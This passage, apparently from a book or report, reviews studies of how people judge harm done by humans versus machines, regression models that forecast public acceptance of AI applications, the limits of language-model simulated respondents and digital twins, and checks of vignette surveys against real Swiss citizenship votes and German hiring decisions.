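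The equation is also less useful for forecasting than it looks. H and I are respondents' own ratings of how harmful and intentional an act seemed, so a firm can't use the number of broken wrists in their place. These ratings already depend on whether respondents read about a human or a machine, and the book calls ignoring this a "heroic assumption". A firm that surveys people to get the ratings could instead ask them how wrong the act was.

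The equation can suggest only whether people will judge the human or the machine more harshly, and even then it can mislead. Two scenarios about accidental killings scored about as high on harm and wrongness as the biased recruiter did, yet people judged the machine more harshly in both. Hidalgo and colleagues conclude that the kind of wrong also matters, with people judging machines more harshly for physical harm and humans more harshly for unfairness. Respondents' gender, education and ethnicity mattered less, typically shifting ratings by about 0.05.

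### Sacrificing one to save four

The best-known claim in this field is that people want machines to be more *utilitarian* than humans, meaning readier to do whatever produces the best total outcome. It comes largely from the mining experiment that Malle and colleagues published in 2015, in which switching a train to another track would kill one miner and save four. People blamed a repairman more for switching the train and a robot more for leaving it alone.

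The blame pattern has held up fairly well, apart from the small, inconclusive replication by Hidalgo and colleagues. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz) reports three more studies that found it.

The pattern is weaker when researchers ask what the agent should do. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, gave the mining story to 1,002 American adults in August 2025. The share who thought it permissible to switch the train was 71.1% for both the repairman and the robot. Slightly more people thought the robot should switch it than thought the repairman should (78.7% against 73.1%), but a difference that size could easily be chance.

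These results are compatible, because someone can think that a repairman and a robot ought to do the same thing and still blame a frightened repairman less for not doing it. Chen and Xie's review of earlier work supports this reading. In stories like the mining one, where the single death is a side effect, people have tended to expect the same of humans and robots but to blame humans less. In stories where the agent must use the victim as a means of saving the others, fewer people thought that a human should sacrifice the victim than thought that a robot should.

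People may also expect machines to be utilitarian without liking it. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, found that people expected AI advisers to give more utilitarian advice but distrusted advisers who did. A firm that programs a robot to minimise total injuries therefore shouldn't assume that the public will approve.

### Outrage at discrimination

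Amazon once developed an algorithm to screen job applications, but it penalised CVs containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". The company scrapped the algorithm amid outrage and said it had never used it. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, reports an experiment based on this case. In it, 240 Americans read that either a human resources specialist or an algorithm had rated CVs from one to five stars and discriminated against women. Respondents thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice than the specialist.

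In seven further studies, Bigman and colleagues found that people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and less likely to hold the company responsible or legally liable. People also gave a company less credit when its algorithm, rather than its staff, reduced inequality. Hidalgo and colleagues had similarly found that people were more willing to promote humans who corrected a bias than machines that did.

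The samples included Americans recruited online, a roughly representative group of people in the UK, and employees of Norwegian technology firms. In the Norwegian sample, even people who said they knew more about AI were less outraged by the algorithm than by a human. So the difference doesn't seem to come simply from not knowing that algorithms can be biased.

Outrage at an algorithm depends on what people know about its programmers. It rose when people read that men at a company known for sexism had created the algorithm. Since journalists covering a real scandal would look for that sort of detail, a vignette that mentions only "an algorithm" may lead researchers to underestimate public outrage.

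Other direct evidence points the opposite way. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies with 1,252 people, who saw algorithms as more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects, so the conflicting results don't come from rival laboratories. The finding of weaker outrage at algorithms is better documented, but a firm would be unwise to rely on it without running its own test.

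In experiments by Hidalgo and colleagues, people assigned more of the responsibility for an offensive advertisement to the company that had commissioned it when the designer was an AI system rather than a human. Bigman and colleagues, however, found that people judged companies less harshly when an algorithm was at fault. Both findings can be true, because Hidalgo and colleagues had asked whether the company or the designer was *more* responsible, and a company can bear a larger share of the responsibility while people are less angry overall. A firm worried about backlash should care more about the anger.

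### How the description changes the judgment

Surveys usually describe a machine in a few words, and those words can change the result. For *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022) recruited 719 people in the UK and kept 625 usable responses. Each person read about "Alice", who was either a human or one of four machines described as differing in *agency* (the ability to plan and act) and *experience* (the ability to feel). They then rated Alice's conduct in nine stories, including the grave, the failed evacuation and the biased admissions. Most of the American results reappeared, with smaller differences.

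Zhang and colleagues fitted the same kind of equation as the book:

Humans: W = 0.161 + 0.204H + 0.372I + 0.226HI

High-agency machines: W = 0.198 + 0.215H + 0.222I + 0.310HI

Low-agency machines: W = 0.198 + 0.380H + 0.222I

The table shows what these equations predict when people rate the harm at 0.8 and the intention at either 0.1 or 0.9.

| Who acted | Serious accident | Serious deliberate harm |
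|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| High-agency machine | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Low-agency machine | 0.52 | 0.70 |

In both columns, people judge a machine more like a human when it has greater agency. A firm that advertises its robot as a capable planner might therefore get more forgiveness for an accident and less for anything that looks deliberate. The result in the second column is less certain, because the median rating of intention was only 0.2.

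Describing the machine as able to feel made no consistent difference. This experiment therefore gives little reason to think that people would judge a delivery robot's crash less harshly if the robot had googly eyes and a name, even if those features made it seem more able to feel.

The coefficients don't carry over from one study to another. The separate effect of intention was negative in the American equations and positive in the British ones. One likely reason is that the American scenarios included good deeds, which seem better when someone does them on purpose, while all nine British stories described harm or wrongdoing.

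Descriptions of a machine's intelligence also affect how moral people think it is. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine preregistered studies with 3,895 people in the UK. In an early study, people read about OmegaAI, a fictional system that had either found a promising vaccine or produced nonsense. On seven-point scales, they rated the successful system as more moral (3.65 against 2.72) and more trustworthy (4.63 against 3.10).

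Finding a vaccine is both good and clever, so the vaccine result could be misleading. Later studies left out the vaccine, and some defined intelligence as only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. People still expected a more intelligent AI to be more motivated to avoid harm, help others and be fair.

But on average, people expected even the vaccine-finding AI to be less moral than an average human. In another study, Myers and Everett had some people read that experts expected AI to surpass human intelligence, and others read that experts expected AI never to match it. The first group rated future AI as more trustworthy (3.80 against 3.26) but also more dangerous (5.08 against 4.05). Advertising a product's intelligence might therefore both win trust and cause alarm. None of these people judged a particular act, so the studies don't show whether they would forgive an intelligent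 machine for a mistake.

Mentioning the people who programmed a machine can also change how the public judges its actions. When Chen and Xie added that the company's engineers had programmed the mining robot, the share who thought it permissible for the robot to switch the train fell from 71.1% to 61.8%, and the share who thought it should do so fell from 78.7% to 68.3%. The figures were similar when the question was about the engineers' decision to program it that way. Chen and Xie suggest that people may hold programmers to stricter rules because programmers, unlike someone standing at the switch, can think in advance. The result needs repeating, since some of the differences in permissibility were only just significant, but it gives a company good reason to test a version of its vignette that mentions the engineers.

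### Applying rules and making decisions

In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray reported nine studies in which people disliked the idea of machines making such decisions, including in driving, law, medicine and the military. More recent work suggests that people mind less when the machine only checks whether others have followed the rules.

Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, described companies that put either an AI system or a human executive in charge of checking that they met ethical standards. People were slightly more willing to buy athletic shoes from the company with the AI (4.88 against 4.53 on a seven-point scale). Australian students reacted similarly to companies selling milk and T-shirts. The difference was larger for a bank (5.24 against 4.21).

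The proposed explanation is that people don't suspect an AI of ulterior motives. They did suspect the AI at the bank less than the executive, but the stories pointed out that executives' pay depended on profits, which gave the human an obvious reason to cheat. The AI's advantage over the executive may be smaller in stories that don't mention how executives are paid.

One of the studies also failed to confirm the explanation. Nyilasy and colleagues told some readers that the AI or the executive had previously put financial gain ahead of ethical guidelines, and expected this warning to remove the AI's advantage. Willingness to buy fell sharply in both cases, but the AI kept about the same small lead. People still suspected the human more, so the test may have failed because the warning didn't make the two look equally greedy.

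In their final study, Nyilasy and colleagues asked 302 Americans whether an AI or a human would produce more ethical outcomes at a clothing company, on a slider from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI). The average was 46.9 when the job was to apply existing labour standards and 34.5 when it was to decide what the standards should be.

People were more open to AI for checking compliance than for making moral decisions, but even for compliance the average was below the midpoint of 50. The apparent preference for AI in the earlier studies may depend on the fact that each participant saw either the human or the AI, not both. It may also depend on the wording, since the final study removed the word "executive" and gave the human a name.

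### What a design team could infer

A team launching delivery robots in an American or British city can be fairly confident that people will judge a robot more harshly than a courier for an accident that injures someone. Hidalgo and colleagues found this pattern in the United States, and the British study largely reproduced it. A team launching in Lagos or Seoul would have much less to rely on. Apart from the Norwegian technology workers, nearly all the evidence here comes from English-speaking countries.

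With all four machines pooled and intention at 0.1, the British equations predict a gap in wrongness of about 0.06 when people rate the harm at 0.3, and about 0.12 when they rate it at 0.8. If acceptability behaves like wrongness, these gaps equal roughly 0.4 and 0.7 points on a seven-point scale. The 1,028 respondents needed to detect a gap of 0.3 points would then be enough for both. These numbers are only a planning guess, because they come from stories about graves and tsunamis.

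Reactions to the blocked ramp are harder to predict because readers may assume that the courier saw the woman and the robot didn't. Suppose they rate the harm at 0.3, the courier's intention at 0.6 and the robot's at 0.1. The equations give a wrongness of 0.49 for the courier and 0.33 for the robot, which reverses the usual gap. The team should test one version in which the courier or robot detects the woman and another in which neither does.

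The team could expect the public to accept software that checks whether robots have obeyed the city's speed limit more readily than software that decides when a robot may break it. It has weaker grounds for predicting how people would react if the routing software gave Black neighbourhoods worse service. They might be less outraged than if a human dispatcher had done the same, but the studies disagree about how much prejudice people see in an algorithm.

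The team also cannot use the difference between how people judge a human and a machine to predict how much disapproval to expect. People could judge the routing software slightly less harshly than the dispatcher and still condemn both, as they did with the biased university recruiter and the biased algorithm.

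## From survey ratings to a forecast of public acceptance

To predict how much disapproval a product will meet, a firm has to model how acceptable people find an action, whether a human or a machine performs it. In a 2026 journal article, Eriksson and colleagues did this with their American ratings of 100 ways to use or treat AI. They think that people judge an unfamiliar use of AI by a few qualities, such as how risky it seems, and that those qualities are enough to predict how acceptable the public will find it.

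### Five qualities and an equation

The 100 applications range from drug discovery to romantic relationships with robots. In a pilot survey of 120 Americans, the researchers tested twelve moral considerations and kept the five that best predicted acceptability: whether the application is risky, benefits someone, is dishonest, is unnatural or reduces accountability.

In the main survey, each person rated 12 applications drawn at random from either 50 personal ones or 50 organisational ones. For each application, they said how much experience they had of it, then ticked any of the five qualities that applied, and finally rated how acceptable it was on a seven-point scale. Each application received about 70 ratings. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?*, the 2025 preprint that describes this procedure, reports 587 respondents, while the published paper reports 589. The preprint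 numbers the scale from 0 to 6.

The prediction comes from a *multiple regression*, an equation that adds up the separate contributions of several measurements:

A = b₀ + b₁R + b₂B + b₃D + b₄U + b₅C

A is an application's average acceptability. R is the share of people who ticked "risky", from 0 to 1, and B, D, U and C are the shares who ticked "benefit", "dishonest", "unnatural" and "reduced accountability". A computer finds the six b's that minimize the total squared error.

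Eriksson and colleagues fitted one equation to all 100 applications and a separate one to each of three groups. An asterisk marks a value that does not differ significantly from zero.

| | Starting value (b₀) | Risk | Benefit | Dishonesty | Unnaturalness | Reduced accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal uses | 3.90 | −1.04 | 2.72 | −1.16 | −1.59 | −0.11* |
| Organisational uses | 5.92 | −1.64 | 1.05* | −2.27 | −2.62 | −0.99 |
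| Treatment of AI | 6.44 | −2.01 | 0.26* | −2.73 | −2.74 | −0.81* |

Take AI that determines criminal sentences without human review. Of the people who saw it, 91% ticked risky, 20% benefit, 39% dishonest, 50% unnatural and 62% reduced accountability. The organisational row then gives

5.92 − (1.64 × 0.91) + (1.05 × 0.20) − (2.27 × 0.39) − (2.62 × 0.50) − (0.99 × 0.62) ≈ 1.83

and the actual average was 1.85. Benefit matters a lot for personal uses and accountability hardly at all, perhaps because people who use AI for their own ends mostly answer to themselves.

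The equation also helps explain answers that look inconsistent. Respondents were fairly comfortable with deleting an AI companion that asks not to be "killed" (4.75), but much less comfortable with a company deceiving an AI about its intended use (2.44). Someone who thought AI systems had rights would presumably mind the deletion more. Only 14% saw the deletion as dishonest, compared with 78% for the deception. Eriksson and colleagues conclude that people were judging the human conduct, not crediting AI with rights.

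### What the 91.4% means

An equation with six adjustable numbers will partly fit accidents in the data. *Leave-one-out testing* guards against this. The researchers set aside one application, say AI sentencing, and fitted the equation to the other 99. They then used it to predict the acceptability of AI sentencing from the qualities people saw in it, and did the same for every other application. The score compares the resulting errors with those of someone who guesses the overall average every time:

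Variance explained = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors ÷ sum of squared differences from the overall average)

The result was 0.914, or 91.4%. The researchers had preregistered a target of 50%.

This is strong evidence that attitudes to AI are orderly, but it doesn't test a forecast of any event. The equation relied on the finding that 91% of people thought AI sentencing was risky, which came from the same people who rated its acceptability later in the same survey. A delivery firm would likewise have to survey residents about the five qualities before it could use the equation, and by adding one question it could ask them how acceptable the robots are. The study didn't compare the ratings with a boycott or a council vote, and according to the preprint, the link between acceptability and behaviour is still unknown.

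The five qualities are more useful for working out why a rating is low. Suppose half of residents say that delivery robots reduce accountability, and the firm thinks it could lower that share to a fifth by printing a name and phone number on each robot. The organisational equation suggests that the rating would rise by about 0.3 points. This estimate treats a correlation as a cause, so the firm should test it by showing the name and number to a random half of its respondents and checking whether they rate the robots higher than the other half do.

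The 91.4% is also so high because it concerns averages. Differences between applications account for only 36.7% of the variance in single ratings, but averaging 70 ratings cancels most of the rest. A standard formula gives the share of variance in the averages that reflects real differences between applications:

(70 × 0.367) ÷ (1 + 69 × 0.367) ≈ 0.98

Predicting one person's rating is much harder. Eriksson and colleagues tried to predict each of the 7,044 ratings with the help of the same person's other 11. When they used only how generous the person tended to be, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.30. It rose to 0.51 when they added how other people saw the application's qualities and how much each quality seemed to matter to this person. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance explained, so even the better model leaves about three quarters of the variation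 in individual ratings unexplained.

### Checks against circularity

Someone who simply dislikes the idea of a robot nanny may tick "risky" and "dishonest" to justify the feeling. Those answers would then be a second measure of dislike, so using them to predict acceptability would be circular.

The five qualities mostly don't rise and fall together, as they would if the ticks measured only dislike. The average correlation between two qualities, ignoring its sign, was 0.26, although the correlation between benefit and unnaturalness was −0.62. People who accepted an application and people who rejected it also broadly agreed about which applications were risky (a correlation of 0.69), but agreed less about which were beneficial (0.31).

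The toughest check gave equal weight to the people who accepted an application and the people who rejected it. For each application, the researchers calculated the share of each group that had ticked each quality, then averaged the two shares. This kept an unpopular application from looking risky just because so many of its raters disliked it. With these measures, the variance explained fell to 46.6%, slightly below the target the researchers had set for their main test.

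They suggest that the true figure is between 46.6% and 91.4%. The lower figure is probably an underestimate. Few people find it acceptable for AI to make decisions about launching nuclear weapons, so one of the two shares for that application must be based on only a few answers, and noisy measurements predict badly. Balancing also removes some real influence, because people who see a risk are more likely to end up rejecting the application. Even so, any report of the 91.4% should include the 46.6%.

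In the survey, people with more experience of AI also found its uses more acceptable overall (a correlation of 0.22, after adjusting for which 12 applications each person saw). People with experience of a particular application tended to see more benefit in it and less risk, dishonesty and unnaturalness. On average, perceptions of the five qualities accounted statistically for about 44% of the link between experience and acceptance. Using an application may make people more accepting of it, but people who already approve of it are also more likely to use it, and a single survey can't separate these two effects.

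### A German survey with two qualities

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar result in Germany using only ratings of risk and benefit. Their 1,100 respondents resembled the German population in age, gender and education. Each read 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do in the next decade, such as "AI raises living standards", and rated how likely, risky, useful and positive each one was. About 230 people rated each statement.

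With every measure on a standardised scale, the equation was roughly

Value = 0.71 × benefit − 0.50 × risk

and it explained 96.4% of the variance in average value, meaning how positive or negative people found a statement. Benefit counted for somewhat more than risk. How likely people thought something was had no significant relation to how much they valued it. On average they expected the scenarios to come true and disliked them, so a firm whose customers call its product inevitable shouldn't count that as support.

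The higher German figure doesn't make the German model better than the American one. "Useful" and "positive" are nearly the same question, and average answers to the two had a correlation of 0.90. Some of the German statements are also worded in a way that already implies something good or bad. The statement with the lowest value was that criminals misuse AI, and the one with the highest was that AI improves our health. Neither describes a product that a company could launch, whereas the American list is much closer to the decisions that firms face. Still, the averages were similarly regular in two countries with different questions, so the regularity is less likely to be a quirk of one survey.

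### Averages and strong objectors

In the American ratings, using AI to monitor public spaces for possible crime averaged 4.35, and using AI to decide which home to buy averaged 4.36. Despite these nearly identical ratings, the monitoring seems much more likely to provoke public protests.

Suppose the delivery firm tests two robots on its acceptability scale from 1 to 7. One is slow and gets in the way a little, while the other is quick but films everyone it passes.

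| Rating | Slow robot | Filming robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 20% |
| 2 | 8% | 8% |
| 3 | 22% | 8% |
| 4 | 36% | 16% |
| 5 | 22% | 21% |
| 6 | 8% | 18% |
| 7 | 2% | 9% |
| **Mean** | **4.0** | **4.0** |

The filming robot has more supporters, since 48% of people rate it above the midpoint, against 32% for the slow one. But ten times as many people also find it completely unacceptable. In a city of 500,000 adults, that is 100,000 strong objectors instead of 10,000. If one in 500 of them complains to the council and nobody else does, the council gets 200 complaints about the filming robot and 20 about the slow one.

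In general, the expected number of complaints is

N × (p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + p₇c₇)

where N is the number of adults, p₁ is the share who give a rating of 1, c₁ is the chance that such a person complains, and so on up the scale. The mean rating is enough to work this out only if the chance of complaining falls by the same amount with every step from 1 to 7. Complaints probably don't work like that. Moving one person from 4 to 1 may produce a complaint, and moving another from 4 to 7 doesn't take it back.

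The firm should therefore report the share of 1s next to the mean. A survey of 1,000 people could easily detect the difference between the two robots, because the margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points on a share of 2% and 2.5 points on a share of 20%. But it would include only about 20 people who gave the slow robot a 1, too few to learn much about who they are. A 1 also doesn't always mean strong feeling, since someone can find a robot completely unacceptable and soon forget about it. The firm could also ask people how much they care and whether they would complain, but it would need to check what people say they would do against what they do.

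### Asking a language model instead

Surveys cost money, and some firms would like to skip them. A *simulated respondent* is a language model that answers a survey as a person or group would. The simplest way to create one is to describe the population to the model and ask for the population's average answer.

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, used AI to predict how appropriate Americans would find the behaviour in 555 everyday scenarios, such as crying on a bus. They told the model to imagine that a number of people from the United States had rated how appropriate the behaviour was, from 0 to 9, and to estimate the average to two decimal places. They asked five times for each scenario, averaged the estimates and compared them with the ratings of 555 Americans.

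OpenAI's GPT-4.5 explained 89% of the variance in the average human ratings, and GPT-5 explained 91%. GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to those averages than any of the 555 people's own ratings were. The comparison is a little unfair to the people, because they were giving their own opinions while the model was estimating the group's. But a firm that wants a forecast needs an estimate of the group's opinion.

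GPT-4.5 put the appropriateness of reading in church at 2.73, while people put it at 6.43. Strimling and colleagues suspect that people had hymns and scripture in mind, while the model's estimate reflected someone reading privately during the service. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tended to err in the same direction on the same scenarios, so averaging several of them removes only part of the error. Models may do worse on new products such as delivery robots, because people have written much less about them than about behaviour in church.

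Model ratings can also change too little when the wording of a scenario changes slightly. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports a test using moral scenarios that humans and models had rated almost identically. After the researchers reworded the scenarios, human ratings changed a good deal (the correlation between old and new ratings was 0.54), while those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed much less, so the match between humans and models became considerably weaker. This is a problem for a firm whose vignettes differ by one word, although both of those models are now old.

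### Predicting the results of experiments

A firm often wants to know how a change would affect ratings, for example whether disclosing an accident would raise them. To simulate an experiment, researchers give the model a description of a person, the text that one group of participants read, and the survey question. They repeat this for many descriptions and every version of the text, then compare the average answers across versions.

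In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments with nationally representative American samples. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85. The version that Nature published in 2026, *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants, and reports that GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled guesses of human forecasters.

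A model could do well by remembering published results, so the researchers looked separately at studies that nobody had published or posted online by the time GPT-4's training data ended. The correlations remained high for these studies, whose results GPT-4 could not have remembered. Correlations were lower in a second set of 15 very large studies, though still comparable to those of experts' pooled forecasts.

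GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the size of effects. Steve Bickley, of the Queensland University of Technology, notes that its predicted effects were around twice as big as the real ones. If the model predicts a human-machine gap of 0.6 points when the true gap is 0.3, the delivery firm would recruit about 257 people instead of the 1,028 it needs, and would probably fail to detect the gap. The firm could use the model to choose the most promising of ten forms of disclosure, but not to decide how many people to survey. Combining the model's predictions with human forecasts worked better than using either alone.

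A firm's simulation can give realistic answers and still misestimate how an intervention would change them. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used data from an experiment that compared 11 ways of encouraging concern about the climate among 59,508 people in 62 countries. Three language models simulated each participant's answers, which were almost as close to the real ones as the predictions of ordinary regressions fitted to human data. But the models' estimates of the interventions' effects were off by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, roughly twice the regressions' error. Across countries, the realism of the answers was almost unrelated to the accuracy of the estimated effects (a correlation of 0.10).

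Predictions of behaviour were the worst. Belief in climate change had a correlation of only 0.11 with taking action among the real participants, but 0.39 among simulated ones, and one style of prompt raised the latter to 0.75. Simulated people's actions matched their beliefs too closely, so a firm that used them to predict complaints from disapproval would probably expect too many. Li and Ji used small, cheap models, and stronger ones might do better.

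### Digital twins

A *digital twin* is a simulated respondent that imitates one real person, usually based on that person's earlier answers. *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations* (2026) describes a website where researchers can upload a survey and run it on a panel of twins.

Early results looked good. Twins built from a panel of 2,058 Americans scored about 0.72 for accuracy. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives their *normalised* accuracy as 0.88. This is the twins' accuracy divided by how accurately people reproduce their own answers when they retake the survey. The adjustment is made because people answer inconsistently, so it would be unreasonable to expect a perfect score from the twins.

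Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the same panel back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, including attitudes to hiring algorithms, and put the same questions to the twins. Each twin's prompt contained the matching panel member's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. For comparison, they also tried prompts with less information.

| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation with the real person |
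|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model with over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between a twin's answer and its human's, as a fraction of the scale. This measure makes the twins look better than they are, because random numbers score 0.629. A simulation that answered 4 for every resident would score 0.72 on the invented filming robot and match the mean exactly, but it would identify none of the residents who object. The correlation is a better measure of whether the twins' answers track those of their own humans, and it is weak, at 0.197.

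Real twins have a milder version of the same fault. Their answers varied less than the human answers on 94% of the outcomes. A firm worried about backlash needs to know how many people would give the lowest ratings, and twins whose answers cluster near the middle could make the filming robot look similar to the slow one. The twins were also less accurate for people with lower incomes, less education or strong political views.

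The twins' averages were off as well, typically by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculate that this is about as accurate as asking ten real people. The delivery firm assumed a standard deviation of 1.7, so the error would be 0.6 points, twice the gap it wants to detect. The twins may also overstate acceptance of the firm's technology, since they were more accepting of algorithmic hiring than the people they were modelled on and found targeted advertising less intrusive.

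The model showed signs of relying on published research. People tend to stick with a preselected option, and the twins showed this tendency strongly in a classic experiment but not in a new one. This is compatible with GPT-4's success on unpublished experiments, because GPT-4 was predicting how averages differ between groups, which a model can do fairly well with little information about any particular person.

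Better methods are helping somewhat. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. Their best model's predictions for unseen studies matched the distribution of human answers 36% more closely. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), replacing a person's full survey transcript with a learned summary raised the share of exactly correct answers from about 57% to 62%, but only for questions about buying products at given prices.

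A stronger model may not be enough. When Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, neither beat the older GPT-4.1 overall, and the best correlation under any setting was 0.23. Some of the more capable models released since then may make better twins, but in August 2026 the ExploraTwin team still described the results as mixed.

van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using Large Language Models as a Source of Human Behavioral Data*, recommend combining simulated answers with real ones. In its basic form, the method has a model predict the answers of a very large group, and surveys a smaller number of real people from it. The estimate is then

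average simulated answer + average of (real answer − simulated answer) among the people surveyed

If the simulated answers are too favorable to technology, the second term corrects for it. How much money this saves depends on how strongly the simulated answers correlate with the real ones. At best, the number of people the firm has to survey falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation. With a correlation of 0.2, that is 4%, or about 41 of the 1,028 residents, and with a correlation of 0.5 it would be 257 residents.

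## Whether answers about imagined cases match real decisions

Even a language model that simulated a survey perfectly would reproduce the survey's mistakes. To find those mistakes, researchers need a *behavioural benchmark*, a record of real decisions to compare with people's answers about imagined ones. Good benchmarks are rare because researchers seldom know what information people had when they made real decisions. A shop's sales records show that a customer bought a kettle, but not whether the customer chose it for its price or its colour.

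### Swiss votes on citizenship

Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on whether individual foreign residents should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet briefly describing each applicant, including age, sex, education, country of origin and language skills. They accepted or rejected each applicant in a secret ballot.

Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, treated these votes as a *natural experiment*, a real situation in which conditions happen to vary much as they would in an experiment. Voters had decided on thousands of applicants with different characteristics, and the researchers knew what the leaflets had told voters, so they could estimate how much each characteristic changed the vote. Origin mattered most, with voters 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to reject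 applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia than otherwise similar applicants from the Netherlands. A good education lowered the chance of rejection by about 3 points, while sex, age and years in the country hardly mattered.

In 2014 the researchers surveyed 1,979 citizens of the same municipalities about invented applicants with the same seven characteristics. Each person saw ten screens in one of five formats. One group read a paragraph about one applicant, much like the leaflet, and another read two such paragraphs. Two more groups saw the information in a table, with either one applicant or two side by side. These four groups accepted or rejected each applicant separately. The fifth group saw two applicants in a table and had to choose one of them. The researchers later used this fifth format with students and staff at a university in Zurich.

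The table compares the survey's estimates of 21 effects with the effects in the real votes. Errors are in percentage points.

| Format | Average error | Largest error | Respondents who accepted everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants in a table | 2 | 9 | 56% |
| Two paragraphs | 3 | 15 | 63% |
| One applicant in a table | 5 | 19 | 70% |
| One paragraph | 4 | 17 | 72% |
| Forced choice between two | 4 | 21 | not possible |
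| Forced choice, university sample | 7 | 28 | not possible |

The best survey format reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants almost exactly. This is impressive because more than ten years separated the survey from the votes, and because the Swiss constitution forbids discrimination by origin, which gave respondents a reason to hide their bias.

The average errors make some of the other formats look more accurate than they were. Most of the real effects were close to zero, so a survey that found no effects would have been nearly right about most of them. People who read one paragraph at a time showed no statistically detectable penalty for any country of origin, even though origin was the main reason for rejections. The average error for their format was still only 4 points.

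The single paragraph did surprisingly badly, given that it looked the most like the leaflet. Hainmueller and colleagues suspect that people who saw one applicant at a time put in less effort. Someone who accepts everybody adds nothing to the estimate of which attributes matter. If 72% of a group accept everybody, the other 28% would have to reject Turkish applicants about 61 percentage points more often than Dutch ones to produce an overall penalty of 17 points. If 56% accept everybody, the others would need a difference of only about 39 points.

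The evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best. People who saw pairs judged twice as many applicants, so they had twice as many chances to reject somebody. They spent only about 60% more time on the task, so they spent less time on each applicant. But showing two applicants in a table also did better than describing two applicants in paragraphs, and the number of applicants can't explain that difference.

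The two options in each Swiss pair could differ in seven ways at once, so it was harder for respondents to see which difference interested the researchers than it would be if they compared two incidents that were identical except that one involved a robot and the other a courier. The Swiss result therefore does not necessarily contradict the advice to show each respondent only one version of a vignette. The delivery firm could test a compromise in which each person rates two incidents that differ in several features, such as who made the delivery, how long the obstruction lasted and what the company did next.

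The results from the university sample should worry anyone who recruits whoever is easiest to reach. Given the same format as the fifth group, these respondents did not penalize Turkish or Yugoslav applicants but penalized Germans and Austrians considerably.

Even the best format badly underestimated how many applicants would fail. It implied that voters would reject about 21% of the real applicants, but they had rejected 37%.

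### German employers and a Turkish name

Forster and Neugebauer found almost the reverse in Germany. In 2022 they sent 3,002 invented applications to employers who were advertising apprenticeships in electronics, laboratory work, administration and media. Each application contained a cover letter, a CV and a school certificate, and the researchers randomly gave each applicant a German or Turkish name. They recorded whether the employer invited the applicant to an interview or an assessment test.

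Eight weeks later, they emailed the same employers an invitation to an online survey, without revealing that the earlier application had been part of a study. The 480 employers who completed it each saw eight applicants, each described by a short cover letter, a CV and an abbreviated certificate, and said which ones they would invite.

In reality, a Turkish name lowered the chance of an invitation by 7 percentage points. In the survey, it lowered it by 0.1 points.

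The survey also failed to predict how employers would treat applicants who had started university and dropped out. In the survey, these applicants did 5 points worse than those who had only finished school. In reality they did 2.8 points better, though that difference could easily be chance. Employers have little reason to hide their views on education, so a wish to look fair can't be the whole explanation for the survey's errors.

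Yet the overall invitation rates were close, at 54% in reality and 59% in the survey. A firm that checked only the totals would have thought the survey worked, even though its results were wrong about what made employers invite people. Even the totals may match partly by chance. The survey included applicants with a lower school certificate, whom employers were 12 percentage points less likely to invite than ordinary school leavers, but the real applications included none. If each level of education appeared equally often, leaving those applicants out would raise the survey's figure to about 62%.

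Forster and Neugebauer looked for a subset of the survey answers that matched employers' real decisions. They divided respondents by how strongly they tended to present themselves in a good light, how long they spent on each applicant, and how seriously they said they took surveys. None of these groups showed the real penalty for a Turkish name. It also made no difference when the researchers kept only the first applicant each person saw, only respondents who did the hiring alone, or only the 61% who said the profiles closely resembled their usual applicants. The mismatch remained even when they compared the two experiments using only employers who had taken part in both, an important check because just 16% had answered the survey.

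The delivery firm should therefore not assume that screening out careless or flattering answers will make its survey predict what people do.

### Why one survey worked and the other didn't

Showing people several options together isn't enough to explain the Swiss success. The German employers made their final choices from a page that listed all eight applicants, and their answers were still misleading.

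Petzold and Wolbring (2019), in *What Can We Learn From Factorial Surveys About Human Behavior?*, suggest that whether survey answers match real decisions depends on social norms and on how much people must sacrifice to follow them. Giving a decent answer in a survey requires no sacrifice. People may behave roughly as they say they would if the decent act also requires little sacrifice in real life, but they may not if it requires a lot.

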